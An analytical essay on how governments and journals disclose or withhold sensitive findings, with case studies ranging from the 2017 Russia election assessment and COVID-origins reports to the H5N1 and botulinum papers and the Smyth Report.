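The assessment published on January 6, 2017 was always meant for the public, because President Obama had asked for a declassified version when he ordered it. In ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) concluded that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election. They had high confidence that he wanted to damage Hillary Clinton and had developed "a clear preference" for Donald Trump. They also judged that Putin "aspired to help" Trump's chances, and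 reported in the key judgments that the CIA and FBI had high confidence in this while the NSA had only moderate confidence.

Each page carried a notice that the conclusions matched those of the secret version but that the full supporting information was missing. One sentence in the report also defined "we" as all three agencies, which removed the ambiguity that Paul Pillar had cited as the reason for dropping the word from the Iraq white paper.

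But readers could not learn why the NSA was less sure. Eight years later, the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) explained that the "aspired" judgment depended mainly on one highly classified report, and that the NSA was uneasy about the lack of corroboration. The assessment's public version did disclose that some judgments about Russian preferences came from the behavior of politicians and state media loyal to the Kremlin. It could also have said that the "aspired" judgment had less support than the others. Even that might have encouraged Russia to look for a source close to Putin, though the published difference in the agencies' confidence already hinted at weaker evidence.

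Volume four of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, released in April 2020, found no significant problems with the assessment's methods and judged its different confidence levels "justified and properly represented". The committee had examined source documents and interviewed the people who wrote and supervised the assessment. It had a Republican majority, and its finding was unanimous (Fandos and Barnes, 2020, *Republican-led review backs intelligence findings on Russian interference*). Much of the committee's report was blacked out. Other disclosures later led the committee's leaders to ask for a new review of the redactions, and they then published more of the report, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner.

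Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee disagreed. They had concluded in 2018 that Russia did not explicitly intend to help Trump win, according to Axios' *Senate Intel affirms that Russia interfered to help Trump in 2016* (2020). Their staff also wrote a secret critique in 2017 and amended it in 2020, PBS reported. The CIA held it until July 2025, when the government declassified it as the committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment* (2025). In the committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025), the majority said it had reviewed every raw intelligence report that the Director of National Intelligence identified as a source for the judgments. Pentchoukov (2025) reported that the staff found most of the judgments sound but thought those about Putin's preference for Trump broke six analytic standards.

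The CIA reviewed the assessment in 2025 under John Ratcliffe, who had been a vocal Trump supporter in Congress (Stars and Stripes, 2025) and had reason to welcome a harsh verdict. The reviewers nevertheless called the overall assessment "defensible" and much of its method robust. It drew on 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources. They objected that the work was rushed, with less than a week for the main authors to write the assessment and less than two days for other agencies to coordinate on it before formal review began. They also objected that the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Defense Intelligence Agency had no part in it. On the disputed judgment, they thought that high confidence was too strong and that the NSA's moderate level fitted Directive 203 better. The secret version also left out credible reports that Putin was more ambivalent about who won, so even a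 perfectly faithful public version would have omitted them.

The CIA's reviewers and the Senate committee disagree about how the assessment used the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia by a former British intelligence officer. The committee reported that the dossier appeared only in a two-page annex and was not used to support any judgment. The reviewers found a reference to the annex in the main text, as the fourth supporting point for the "aspired" judgment. If the reviewers are right, the committee's account was too generous. The annex was attached only to the most secret version, so readers of the public version could not have known about the problem.

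The 2025 announcements were far less careful than the documents they introduced. When Ratcliffe released the CIA review, he wrote that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence" but did not mention that the review largely supported their findings, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel's *The CIA supports the conclusion that Russia helped Trump win in 2016*. In *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, DiResta (2025) accused him of encouraging the rewriting of history.

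Three weeks later, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, published the House staff critique with ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), a press release alleging a "treasonous conspiracy". The release listed the critique's most damaging findings but left out its finding that most of the judgments were sound. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard's Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) called the accusation baseless. The Daily Herald reported that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into Obama-era officials. Anyone who read only the announcements would have thought that reviewers had discredited the 2017 assessment, but their main objection was to how confident two agencies had been about one judgment.

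### The origins of COVID-19

The public summaries on the origins of COVID-19 reported the agencies' differing views instead of a single conclusion. In August 2021 ODNI published a short account of a review that President Biden had ordered in May. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the first human infection probably came from natural contact with an animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that a laboratory accident was more likely, and three could not decide. The agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon. ODNI published a longer version that October, with more of the reasoning on each side.

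This was an honest account of how divided the agencies were, but ODNI did not name them, so readers could not tell which side had the relevant expertise. In early 2023, the FBI's director said publicly that the FBI was the agency with moderate confidence in a laboratory accident. Newspapers also reported that the Energy Department had moved from undecided to favoring that explanation, with low confidence.

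Congress then passed the COVID-19 Origin Act with no votes against it, and Biden signed it in March 2023. The law gave ODNI 90 days to declassify "any and all" information on possible links between the pandemic and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studied coronaviruses. ODNI could redact only what it needed to protect sources and methods. The law also called for the names and other details of laboratory researchers who fell ill in autumn 2019.

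ODNI published a short report a few days after the deadline. It named the FBI and the Energy Department as favoring the laboratory accident explanation and the CIA as undecided. It also confirmed that several researchers at the institute had been ill that autumn, some with symptoms consistent with both COVID-19 and other illnesses. The report did not name the researchers and included few of the underlying documents. Senator Josh Hawley, who had introduced the law, was among those who complained that the report was not what Congress had ordered.

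The critics had a good case on the text of the law, because Congress had asked for information with specific redactions and ODNI had written a new summary instead. But the report also explained that its most striking fact, the sick researchers, called for caution because their symptoms did not settle the question. Publishing the researchers' names alone would have exposed them to suspicion without making the evidence much stronger.

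In January 2025 the CIA began to favor a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Later that year the White House published *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page whose subtitle calls a laboratory leak the "true origins" of COVID-19. No agency had publicly expressed more than moderate confidence in a leak, so the page went much further beyond the agencies' assessments than any wording change in the Iraq white paper did.

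Access to the records was still in dispute in 2026. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026) that Gabbard had released documents in June. She said they showed that Anthony Fauci, formerly the top US infectious disease official, had influenced the assessments and later denied such contacts under oath. In November a retired CIA officer challenged ODNI's claim that it could not release more, saying that intelligence reports on COVID's origins had stayed readable after redaction. Kamb (2026) reported this in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for disclosure.

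### Warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the US and British governments released a series of short warnings instead of one formal assessment. In early December 2021, US officials let the Washington Post report that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, and supplied satellite images. In January, Britain said that Russia was looking for someone to lead a puppet government in Kyiv, and named a former Ukrainian member of parliament as a possible candidate. On February 3, US officials said that Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners.

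The officials described the alleged plots in detail but said little about how they knew. When they announced the fake video, an Associated Press reporter asked the State Department spokesman for evidence and mentioned Iraq's missing weapons. The spokesman replied in effect that the declassified statement was the evidence. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic. French intelligence had also doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion, and in March the head of France's armed forces acknowledged that the Americans had been right.

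The invasion confirmed the main warning within about three months, but not the smaller ones. The fake video never appeared as described, and nobody outside the governments can tell whether the claim was wrong or the announcement made Russia drop the plan. Because the main warning was right, observers have tended to give the smaller claims more credit than the evidence supports. After the invasion, NBC News reported that US officials had released some claims on weak evidence, partly to deter Russia, including one that Russia might use chemical weapons in Ukraine. A government that wants to prevent an event has a reason to speak before it is sure, but it can still state how confident it is.

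### A register published every few years

Since 2008 the British government has routinely published the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the worst emergencies that might hit the country, from floods to terrorist attacks. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee criticized the secrecy around this work, partly because people outside central government need the information to prepare.

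The August 2023 edition was much closer to the classified assessment. It covered 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020. For most of them, the government described a reasonable worst case and rated the risk's likelihood and impact. It gave a pandemic, for instance, a 5 to 25 percent chance within five years and the highest impact rating. The government still withheld some sensitive risks and details, but hospital managers and local councils could now see roughly what ministers saw.

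Because each edition of the register has a similar form, outsiders can check old ones for mistakes. In 2017 the government expected an outbreak of a new infectious disease other than pandemic flu to kill up to 100 people in Britain, but COVID-19 killed more than 200,000. Researchers could find this error without waiting for a leak or a new law. A regular schedule also makes it harder to suspect that officials timed publication to win an argument, as critics suspected with Iraq and the Russia assessment. The register's task is easier, however, because it mostly describes hazards and rarely accuses a particular government of anything.

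### What reviewers rewarded, and what politics explains

Most of the parts of these releases that held up best were printed disagreements. Both the Senate committee and the CIA's later reviewers accepted the NSA's moderate confidence, even though they disagreed about the other two agencies' high confidence. In 2017, the NSA's lower confidence was the best sign that one judgment was weaker than the rest, and a phrase like the Iraq white paper's "most analysts" would have hidden it. The COVID-19 summaries handled disagreement well but were slow to name the agencies, and outsiders spent two years trying to learn which agency held which view.

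Writing for the public from the start also seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker. The Iran key judgments included definitions, dissents and a comparison with earlier work, but they still misled people because the opening sentence assumed knowledge that the public lacked. The Russia assessment was written with publication in mind and avoided that problem. Its reception was at least as bitter, though, because the subject was divisive however well the assessment was written.

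The public warnings about Ukraine are well regarded mainly because Russia did invade. If Putin had called off the invasion at the last minute, the same warnings, based on the same evidence, would probably now be seen as a cautionary example, like the claims about Iraq's weapons.

Politicians tended to judge a finding according to whom it helped. Reviewers with access to the secret evidence were less predictable, and some of their most important findings went against their own side. A Republican-led Senate committee endorsed an assessment that a Republican president had attacked for years, House Republican staff accepted most of its judgments, and analysts working for Ratcliffe called it defensible. These concessions deserve more weight than the criticisms in the same documents because the reviewers had little to gain by making them.

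The CIA routinely reviews its work on controversial subjects, but officers told the 2025 reviewers that nobody had done so straight after the Russia assessment because it was too politically sensitive. On December 30, 2016, the two leaders of the CIA center responsible for Russia asked the agency's director to remove the "aspired" judgment. They considered it weakly supported and unnecessary, and warned that including it would "open up a line of very politicized inquiry". The director kept it, and more than eight years later critics still attacked it more than any other part of the assessment.

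## What happened when biological findings were withheld?

Biologists who cut a dangerous method from a paper also hide it from other biologists, who may need it to prepare a defense or check whether the paper is right. Disputes since 2005 over several papers and one secret government study show how withholding hindered these researchers, but they show much less about whether it stopped anyone dangerous.

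### The bird flu papers

By 2011 two teams of scientists had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In nature H5N1 rarely infects people and very rarely passes between them, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it had died. Holtcamp (2012) noted in *One Study, Two Paths* that experts dispute this figure because it leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor.

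Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on research that others could misuse, to read both drafts. The board had no legal power to stop or change a paper, as Epstein explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). It had ruled only once before, in 2005, when it quickly supported publishing an experiment that recreated the 1918 flu virus, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*.

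This time the members voted unanimously for cuts. In December 2011 they advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) includes the reasons they gave the following month. They thought the potential harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. But they wanted the basic result made public, because until then nobody had been sure that H5N1 could acquire the ability to spread between mammals, and governments could now prepare for it.

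For the cuts to work, flu researchers and health officials needed another way to get the missing details. The US government said it was setting up a secure system for this. *Science* agreed to the cuts on condition that the government supply a "written, transparent plan" for sharing the details with responsible scientists who asked. But as Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp, "no agency was willing to take it on".

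In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They concluded that redacting them was "not viable". No system existed for sending the details to laboratories in many countries and keeping them confidential, and the participants did not think anyone could build one quickly. They had not agreed on basic questions such as which organization would decide who got access. Some also said that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because both teams had used standard methods. Health officials wanted to know the mutations so that they could watch for them in wild viruses.

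The WHO group was not neutral, because it included the researchers who had done the work and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, which had an interest in seeing everything. Still, its practical objection was sound, since the American officials who favored redaction couldn't name a system either.

The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised drafts, unpublished data and a classified briefing. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

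| Point in dispute | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No. His altered virus did not seem to be both highly harmful and able to spread through the air | Yes. It spread between ferrets and seemed as harmful as the virus he started with |
| Would the data help health officials? | Yes, with surveillance, risk assessment and the choice of vaccines | Not soon. Wild viruses may evolve differently, and surveillance is too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain |
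| Would withholding do harm? | Yes. Other countries might stop sharing information with the United States | Cooperation matters, but publication would probably bring few benefits in the near term |

The first disagreement was about a fact. In January the board's members wrote that one team's virus kept its "high pathogenicity", meaning its power to cause severe disease. In March, after the researchers clarified their results, two-thirds of the voting members no longer thought so. For about three months, the public had an official warning that probably overstated the virus's danger. Other flu scientists could not correct it because they could not read the papers.

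The revised evidence may not fully explain the vote. Berns said that officials had also found they "couldn't make redaction work". *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) says the board had learned that, because of export controls and other obstacles, the scientists had to publish all of their methods and results or none. (Export rules generally exempt research that anyone can read, but not details that a scientist sends privately to a colleague abroad.) Several of the paper's authors had sat on the board. If they are right, the members were choosing in March between full publication and no publication. Some of the 12 may have voted for full publication because they thought the warning too important to suppress, even if they would still have preferred to cut the methods.

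The government accepted the board's advice on April 20, according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*, and both papers came out in 2012. All 18 voting members, including the six dissenters, agreed that the government urgently needed a system for sharing sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them. That March, the government also issued a policy to identify risky projects when scientists apply for funding, before there is a finished paper. Epstein traces the policy's successors up to 2024 and notes that they all covered only government-funded research.

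### A toxin that existing medicine could stop

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health announced the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. Bacteria make the toxin, which is among the most poisonous substances known. The team had found the new type in a sample from a sick baby and reported that the available antitoxins did not work against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* usually required the genetic sequence, but it let them leave it out in case someone used it to make a weapon.

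Casadevall and colleagues praised the decision two months later. They knew of no earlier life sciences paper that had omitted data for security reasons, and they saw this case as proof that redaction could work when authors and editors were willing. They expected the secrecy to be temporary, because somebody would soon develop an antitoxin. But they asked how other scientists would get the sequence to confirm the finding, and who would count as a responsible scientist.

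In practice Arnon decided who got access, and he turned nearly everyone away. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). At a meeting in May 2012, officials from several federal agencies also asked for it so that they could test the treatments in the national stockpile. That September Michael Kurilla, a biodefense official at the National Institutes of Health, wrote to Arnon that if the talks stayed unproductive he would "simply declare defeat". After the papers came out, botulinum researchers in Germany and Wisconsin asked for the sequence or the strain and got neither. Both doubted that the toxin was a new type. The German researcher, Andreas Rummel, suggested that it might be a hybrid of known types.

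Rummel was right. Less than a year after the CDC received the strain, its scientists had found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked against it, as Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of these early results, published the sequence that December. The full study appeared in June 2015 in the journal that had published the original claim. The study's lead author, Susan Maslanka of the CDC, told CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, that the Californians had probably used an older and weaker military antitoxin, though she called this a guess.

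California withheld the sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work. Because it withheld both the sequence and the bacteria, other laboratories could not find out that one antitoxin did work. The CDC waited more than two years for the strain, then tested it in less than a year. If the CDC had received the strain when it first asked, it could probably have found the mistake before the paper appeared. The missing sequence mattered more to university laboratories, which could have compared it with known toxins. Rummel said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories around the world recognize the toxin in patients.

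Readers also got a false account of who had approved the secrecy. The California health department told reporters that it had withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies, but later admitted that this was untrue. A commentary in the journal stated that a committee from several branches of government had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. Korch (2014) replied for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that officials had never seen the manuscripts, had no power to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. Such errors do more harm when a paper is redacted, because readers who cannot check the data rely more on claims of official review.

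Arnon worried that hackers would steal the sequence, or that anyone could demand it under California's public records law. Leonard Smith, an army scientist and friend of Arnon's who had wanted the strain, called the decision a judgment call and would not say whether Arnon was wrong. The department said it had chosen to proceed carefully because it saw no immediate threat. But its own paper had reported a poison with no working antidote, which does not seem like a reason to wait.

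One of the journal's reviewers had proposed a better plan before publication. The reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence at once was too risky, but wanted to wait a year or two, until there were treatments, and then publish everything. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, had joined in praising the redaction in 2013. In 2015 he still thought the journal had been right to publish the warning without the sequence, but he argued that California should have shared the strain sooner and could have given the sequence to other laboratories in confidence. To prevent scientists from using secrecy against their rivals, he suggested that a third party with no stake in the research hold such data, or that every restriction have an expiry date.

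### Giving the data to a third party

Ten years later, a team led by Microsoft tried something close to Keim's proposal. Companies that make DNA to order commonly use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes how the team tested whether AI could disguise toxins from this software. They used AI design tools to rewrite toxic proteins, and the software missed thousands of the new versions. In Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the project's leader, Eric Horvitz, claimed only that the redesigned proteins would keep their structure and "potentially" their function. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous.

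The researchers and the screening companies improved the software and distributed the new version to DNA suppliers around the world. *Science* published the paper afterward, on October 2, 2025. The details might still help someone order from a supplier that had not updated its software.

The team withheld the sensitive parts of its data and code from publication and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers can apply for access. They tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the complete software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.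 IBBIS can release material to everyone once the danger has passed, and another organization would take over if IBBIS closed.

These rules settle most of the questions that the WHO's participants could not answer in 2012, including who holds the data and who decides on access. They also keep authors from blocking their critics the way Arnon did. They help the public less, because a researcher who finds a mistake in the restricted material may not be free to explain it. Other readers might then learn only that a qualified person disagrees.

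Microsoft described the scheme the week the paper came out, before there was any use to report. To judge how well it works, outsiders would need to know how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused and how long its decisions take. Speed may matter as much as fairness. The CDC clearly had a legitimate need for the botulinum strain, and it still waited more than two years.

Others want to extend the idea from data to AI tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, proposes access tiers based on a tool's risk, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to verify them.

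### Errors in a secret risk model

Secrecy can also hide mistakes in a document that officials already rely on. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment and classified it as secret. Its analysts ranked 28 biological agents to help the government decide which defenses to pay for. They asked experts how likely terrorists were to take each step toward an attack, multiplied the answers, and combined the result with computer estimates of casualties.

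DHS asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, to review the method. The council published its review in September 2008, after DHS had declassified parts of the assessment for it. In a separate article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five members of the committee objected that the model treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures, although terrorists choose their attacks to exploit weaknesses.

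Suppose, for example, that experts think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a terrorist group will choose a certain target, a 1 in 20 chance that it will choose a certain agent, and a 1 in 10 chance that it will manage to obtain it. The model multiplies these to get a probability of 1 in 20,000. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, its score is half a death. But the group may choose this target and agent because they are the deadliest combination it can find. The first two probabilities are then close to 1, and the score rises to about 1,000 deaths.

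The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) also found that the models of how disease would spread needed figures nobody had measured, so the results looked far more precise than they were. It reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had "corrupted results". The committee unanimously judged DHS's assessment unsuitable for managing risk and advised the department not to base future ones on it.

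DHS (2008) contested nearly all of this in a reply to a draft of the review. It admitted one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results. It argued that the experts had already accounted for terrorists' intelligence in their probabilities, and that a second, simpler analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the rankings. It also objected that the committee's preferred models assumed terrorists would know which attack would do the most harm, which even the US government could not always predict.

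The last objection is a good one, because a group that misjudges its options will not choose the worst attack. But DHS did not really answer the criticism that matters most for spending, which is that terrorists may switch targets if the government protects one, and a probability that experts fixed beforehand cannot account for that.

In an interim report in early 2007, the committee called the method "adequate but incomplete". In its final report, it advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. The committee explained that it had received a copy of the assessment only after the interim report. DHS answered that its security records showed copies going to the chair, another member and the Academies' headquarters in October 2006. Despite this dispute, both sides agreed that the committee took a much harsher view once it had read the assessment itself, so reviewers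 who see only briefings may be too lenient.

DHS wrote its reply to the draft review while checking the draft for secrets, so the agency was also deciding how much of the criticism against it the public could read. In this case, the published review was still severe. DHS then publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left it to decide which ones qualified.

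A ranking of biological agents by the harm they could do may well deserve secrecy, because terrorists could use it to choose a weapon. But DHS could have published the analysts' method for combining probabilities in 2006, using made-up numbers, and outside statisticians could have raised the problem two years sooner.

### A paper the government wanted stopped

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University wrote a paper on what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin into the US milk supply. They estimated the deaths and economic damage and showed where the industry was vulnerable. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish it in late May when the Department of Health and Human Services objected. Stewart Simonson, who was in charge of emergency preparedness at the department, complained of "very detailed information on vulnerability nodes"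 and precise doses, according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*.

PNAS held the paper back for four weeks and published it on June 28, McCook reported in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*. According to BioEd Online, the journal made no substantive changes. The delay could not have kept the basic idea secret, because Wein had already described the scenario in the *New York Times* in May, as the National Academies' *Addressing Foodborne Threats to Health* (2006) recounts.

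Bruce Alberts, who later set conditions for cutting the flu paper at *Science*, was president of the National Academy of Sciences when the milk paper was published. In an accompanying editorial, he argued that there was "everything to be gained by alerting the public and state governments". The federal government was trying to get every dairy to follow voluntary pasteurization guidelines that would protect the milk, and states could help. Wein estimated that removing the threat would cost about one cent per half-gallon (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

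HHS was not persuaded. Its spokesman warned that the consequences "could be dire" and pointed out that HHS, not the Academy, would have to deal with them. This was a fair complaint about who was taking the risk, but publication had a clear purpose, since dairies and state officials could use the warning to fix the weakness cheaply.

Alberts's argument is stronger for publishing the warning than for publishing the exact doses. States could have pressed dairies to change their heating without knowing how much toxin an attacker would need. But other scientists needed the figures behind the estimated death toll to check it, and it did need checking. Wein acknowledged that the true toll might be lower because dairies had changed their pasteurization since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Alberts's editorial agreed. Readers learned of this possible exaggeration as soon as the paper came out,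 whereas in the botulinum case they waited more than a year.

### What "no known misuse" can show

Nobody is publicly known to have attacked the milk supply this way in the 21 years since. This is evidence against the prediction that publication would quickly lead to disaster, but it doesn't rule out a yearly risk of a few percent, which would be alarming for an attack that might kill hundreds of thousands of people. Suppose the chance of an attack is the same every year. If it were 1 in 5, the chance of 21 years without an attack would be less than 1 percent, so the true figure is almost certainly lower than 1 in 5. If it were 1 in 20, the chance of 21 years without an attack would be 34 percent, and if it were 1 in 100, 81 percent.

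These figures also describe the risk of an attack from any cause, while the dispute was about how much the paper added to that risk. Measuring that would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without the paper. The cases here offer only a crude comparison. The botulinum sequence was secret until December 2014 and has been public since, and there is no known attack with that toxin from either period. The flu papers have been available in full since 2012, and nobody is known to have used them to make a weapon. Because no attacks are known under either withholding or publication, neither side can use their absence as evidence that its policy works.

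Biological attacks are also so rare that most years would pass without one, whatever journals published. When Holtcamp wrote in 2012, the only terrorist group known to have used a biological agent in the United States was a cult in Oregon, which contaminated salad bars with salmonella in 1984. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed.

Harm can take a long time to appear, and it may come from people no reviewer was worried about. In 1943 Arthur Galston, a botany student, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. A security reviewer at the time would probably have found nothing to cut from it. Military researchers later used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that US forces sprayed over Vietnam about two decades after the thesis and that has damaged people's health ever since.

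The risk from publishing a finding may also change over time. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, expect AI to let people do some kinds of dangerous research faster and more cheaply. A paper that was of little practical use to an amateur in 2005 may be more useful to one who can ask a model to explain it. Pannu and colleagues also repeat a warning from an older National Academies panel that it is futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. An editor who cuts the passages that look dangerous today may therefore cut the wrong ones.

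Controlled access can produce better evidence than silence. IBBIS learns who wants the sensitive data and their stated reasons, and NTI argues that managed access provides a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool. Several suspicious applications in one year would show that somebody was looking for the material, which researchers who publish openly would probably never discover. But a careful attacker would not apply under a real name, and one who could work out the missing details alone would not need to apply.

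## Can readers work out what was removed?

Readers can often recover part of what an editor cuts. They compare editions, notice where the cuts are, study any advice that comes with the text, and combine facts that seem harmless on their own. The best-known example is the US government's book about its atomic bomb project, published days after it first used the bomb.

### The Smyth Report

Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, wrote the Smyth Report as an official account for the project's director, General Leslie Groves. President Truman approved its release on August 9, 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing. Princeton University Press published a tidier edition in September and sold almost 127,000 copies. Smyth and his colleagues wanted citizens to understand the new weapon, while Groves also wanted the report to mark the limit of what people could discuss.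 His foreword warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more could face severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

Smyth and Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, agreed on written rules for what to include. A fact had to matter for understanding the project or be likely to help American scientists. It also had to be fairly safe, and there were four ways to qualify:

- Competent scientists already knew it.
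- They could deduce it from what they knew, once they heard that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- A group of 15 scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

These rules were sensible because they were based on what the book would add to what a rival could find out anyway. They let through most of the nuclear physics but kept out much of the chemistry and metallurgy and nearly all the work on the weapon itself, which left a lopsided picture even where every remaining sentence was true. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz has argued that, as a result, the public came to see the bomb as mainly the achievement of physicists.

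People still argue about why the account is slanted. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, discussed a magazine article claiming that officials had distorted the history to stop people comparing the bomb to poison gas. Wellerstein agreed that officials cared how the history would affect public opinion, but noted that historians had not traditionally counted this among the officials' motives. Readers who notice a gap will look for a reason and may pick the wrong one.

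The August edition mentioned an unforeseen problem that had nearly stopped the plutonium-making reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Groves had considered this a borderline secret. The sentence is missing from the Princeton edition, evidently because someone had second thoughts. In January 1946 the Soviet government published a Russian translation and printed some 30,000 copies. The translation mainly follows the Princeton edition but includes the missing sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish reviewed it in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had gone through the book in great detail. He thought it very unlikely that the Soviets had missed the references about which Americans hoped "maybe they won't notice".

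The translation proves only that the Soviets had the sentence and chose to print it. The usual conclusion, that the cut drew attention to the problem, is plausible, but they may just have wanted a complete text. The British edition of 1945 and a US government reprint in 1947 also kept the sentence, so the censors had not removed it everywhere. The deletion protected nothing, because about a thousand copies of the first edition were already in circulation.

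Soviet scientists consulted the book when they ran into obstacles. It is hard to say how much time the book saved them, because the Soviet Union also had spies inside the American project.

### How much a gap gives away

Suppose a safety agency warns the public that one of eight popular door locks has a serious flaw, but does not name the lock. If all eight are equally likely, a burglar needs three yes-or-no questions to identify it, because each answer can halve the list. Information theorists call this 3 bits of uncertainty. The agency then advises owners to fit a metal plate, which fits only two of the eight locks. The burglar now needs only one question, so the advice has revealed 2 of the 3 bits. If examining a lock takes a month, the longest possible search has shrunk from eight months to two.

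The agency cannot drop the advice, because the warning was meant to protect owners. It could recommend a plate that fits four of the locks. That would leave 2 bits of uncertainty about which lock is faulty, but the owners of three sound locks, rather than one, would buy a plate they don't need. People used much the same reasoning to guess which encryption the December 2026 warning concerned.

Readers can also combine small clues. Suppose one office reveals that the faulty lock has a round key, as four of the eight do, and another reveals that it has a brass case, as four also do. Each office can honestly claim to have left four possibilities. But if only two locks have both features, a burglar who reads both statements has narrowed the choice to two, just like one who read the advice about the plate. A third clue that halved the possibilities again would identify the lock.

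In real cases, the possibilities are rarely equally likely, and an editor seldom knows what readers already know. But the editor can still list the possibilities and count how many the planned release would rule out.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Smyth's rule about 15 scientists and a year depended on guesswork. Two decades later, a weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how far outsiders could get. American analysts used the term "Nth country problem" for the possibility that an unknown number of other countries might get the bomb. In 1964 the laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from public sources alone (National Security Archive, 2025). Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

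*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains how the laboratory kept its own secrets out of the test. The three physicists had new doctorates and no training in several subjects that weapons designers need. Laboratory staff ran calculations and experiments for them on request, using only public knowledge, but volunteered nothing. Jim Frank, who introduced the later briefings on the project, compared the staff to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the driver is heading the wrong way. The physicists and the committee overseeing them could communicate only in writing, because "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might have revealed whether the physicists were on the right track.

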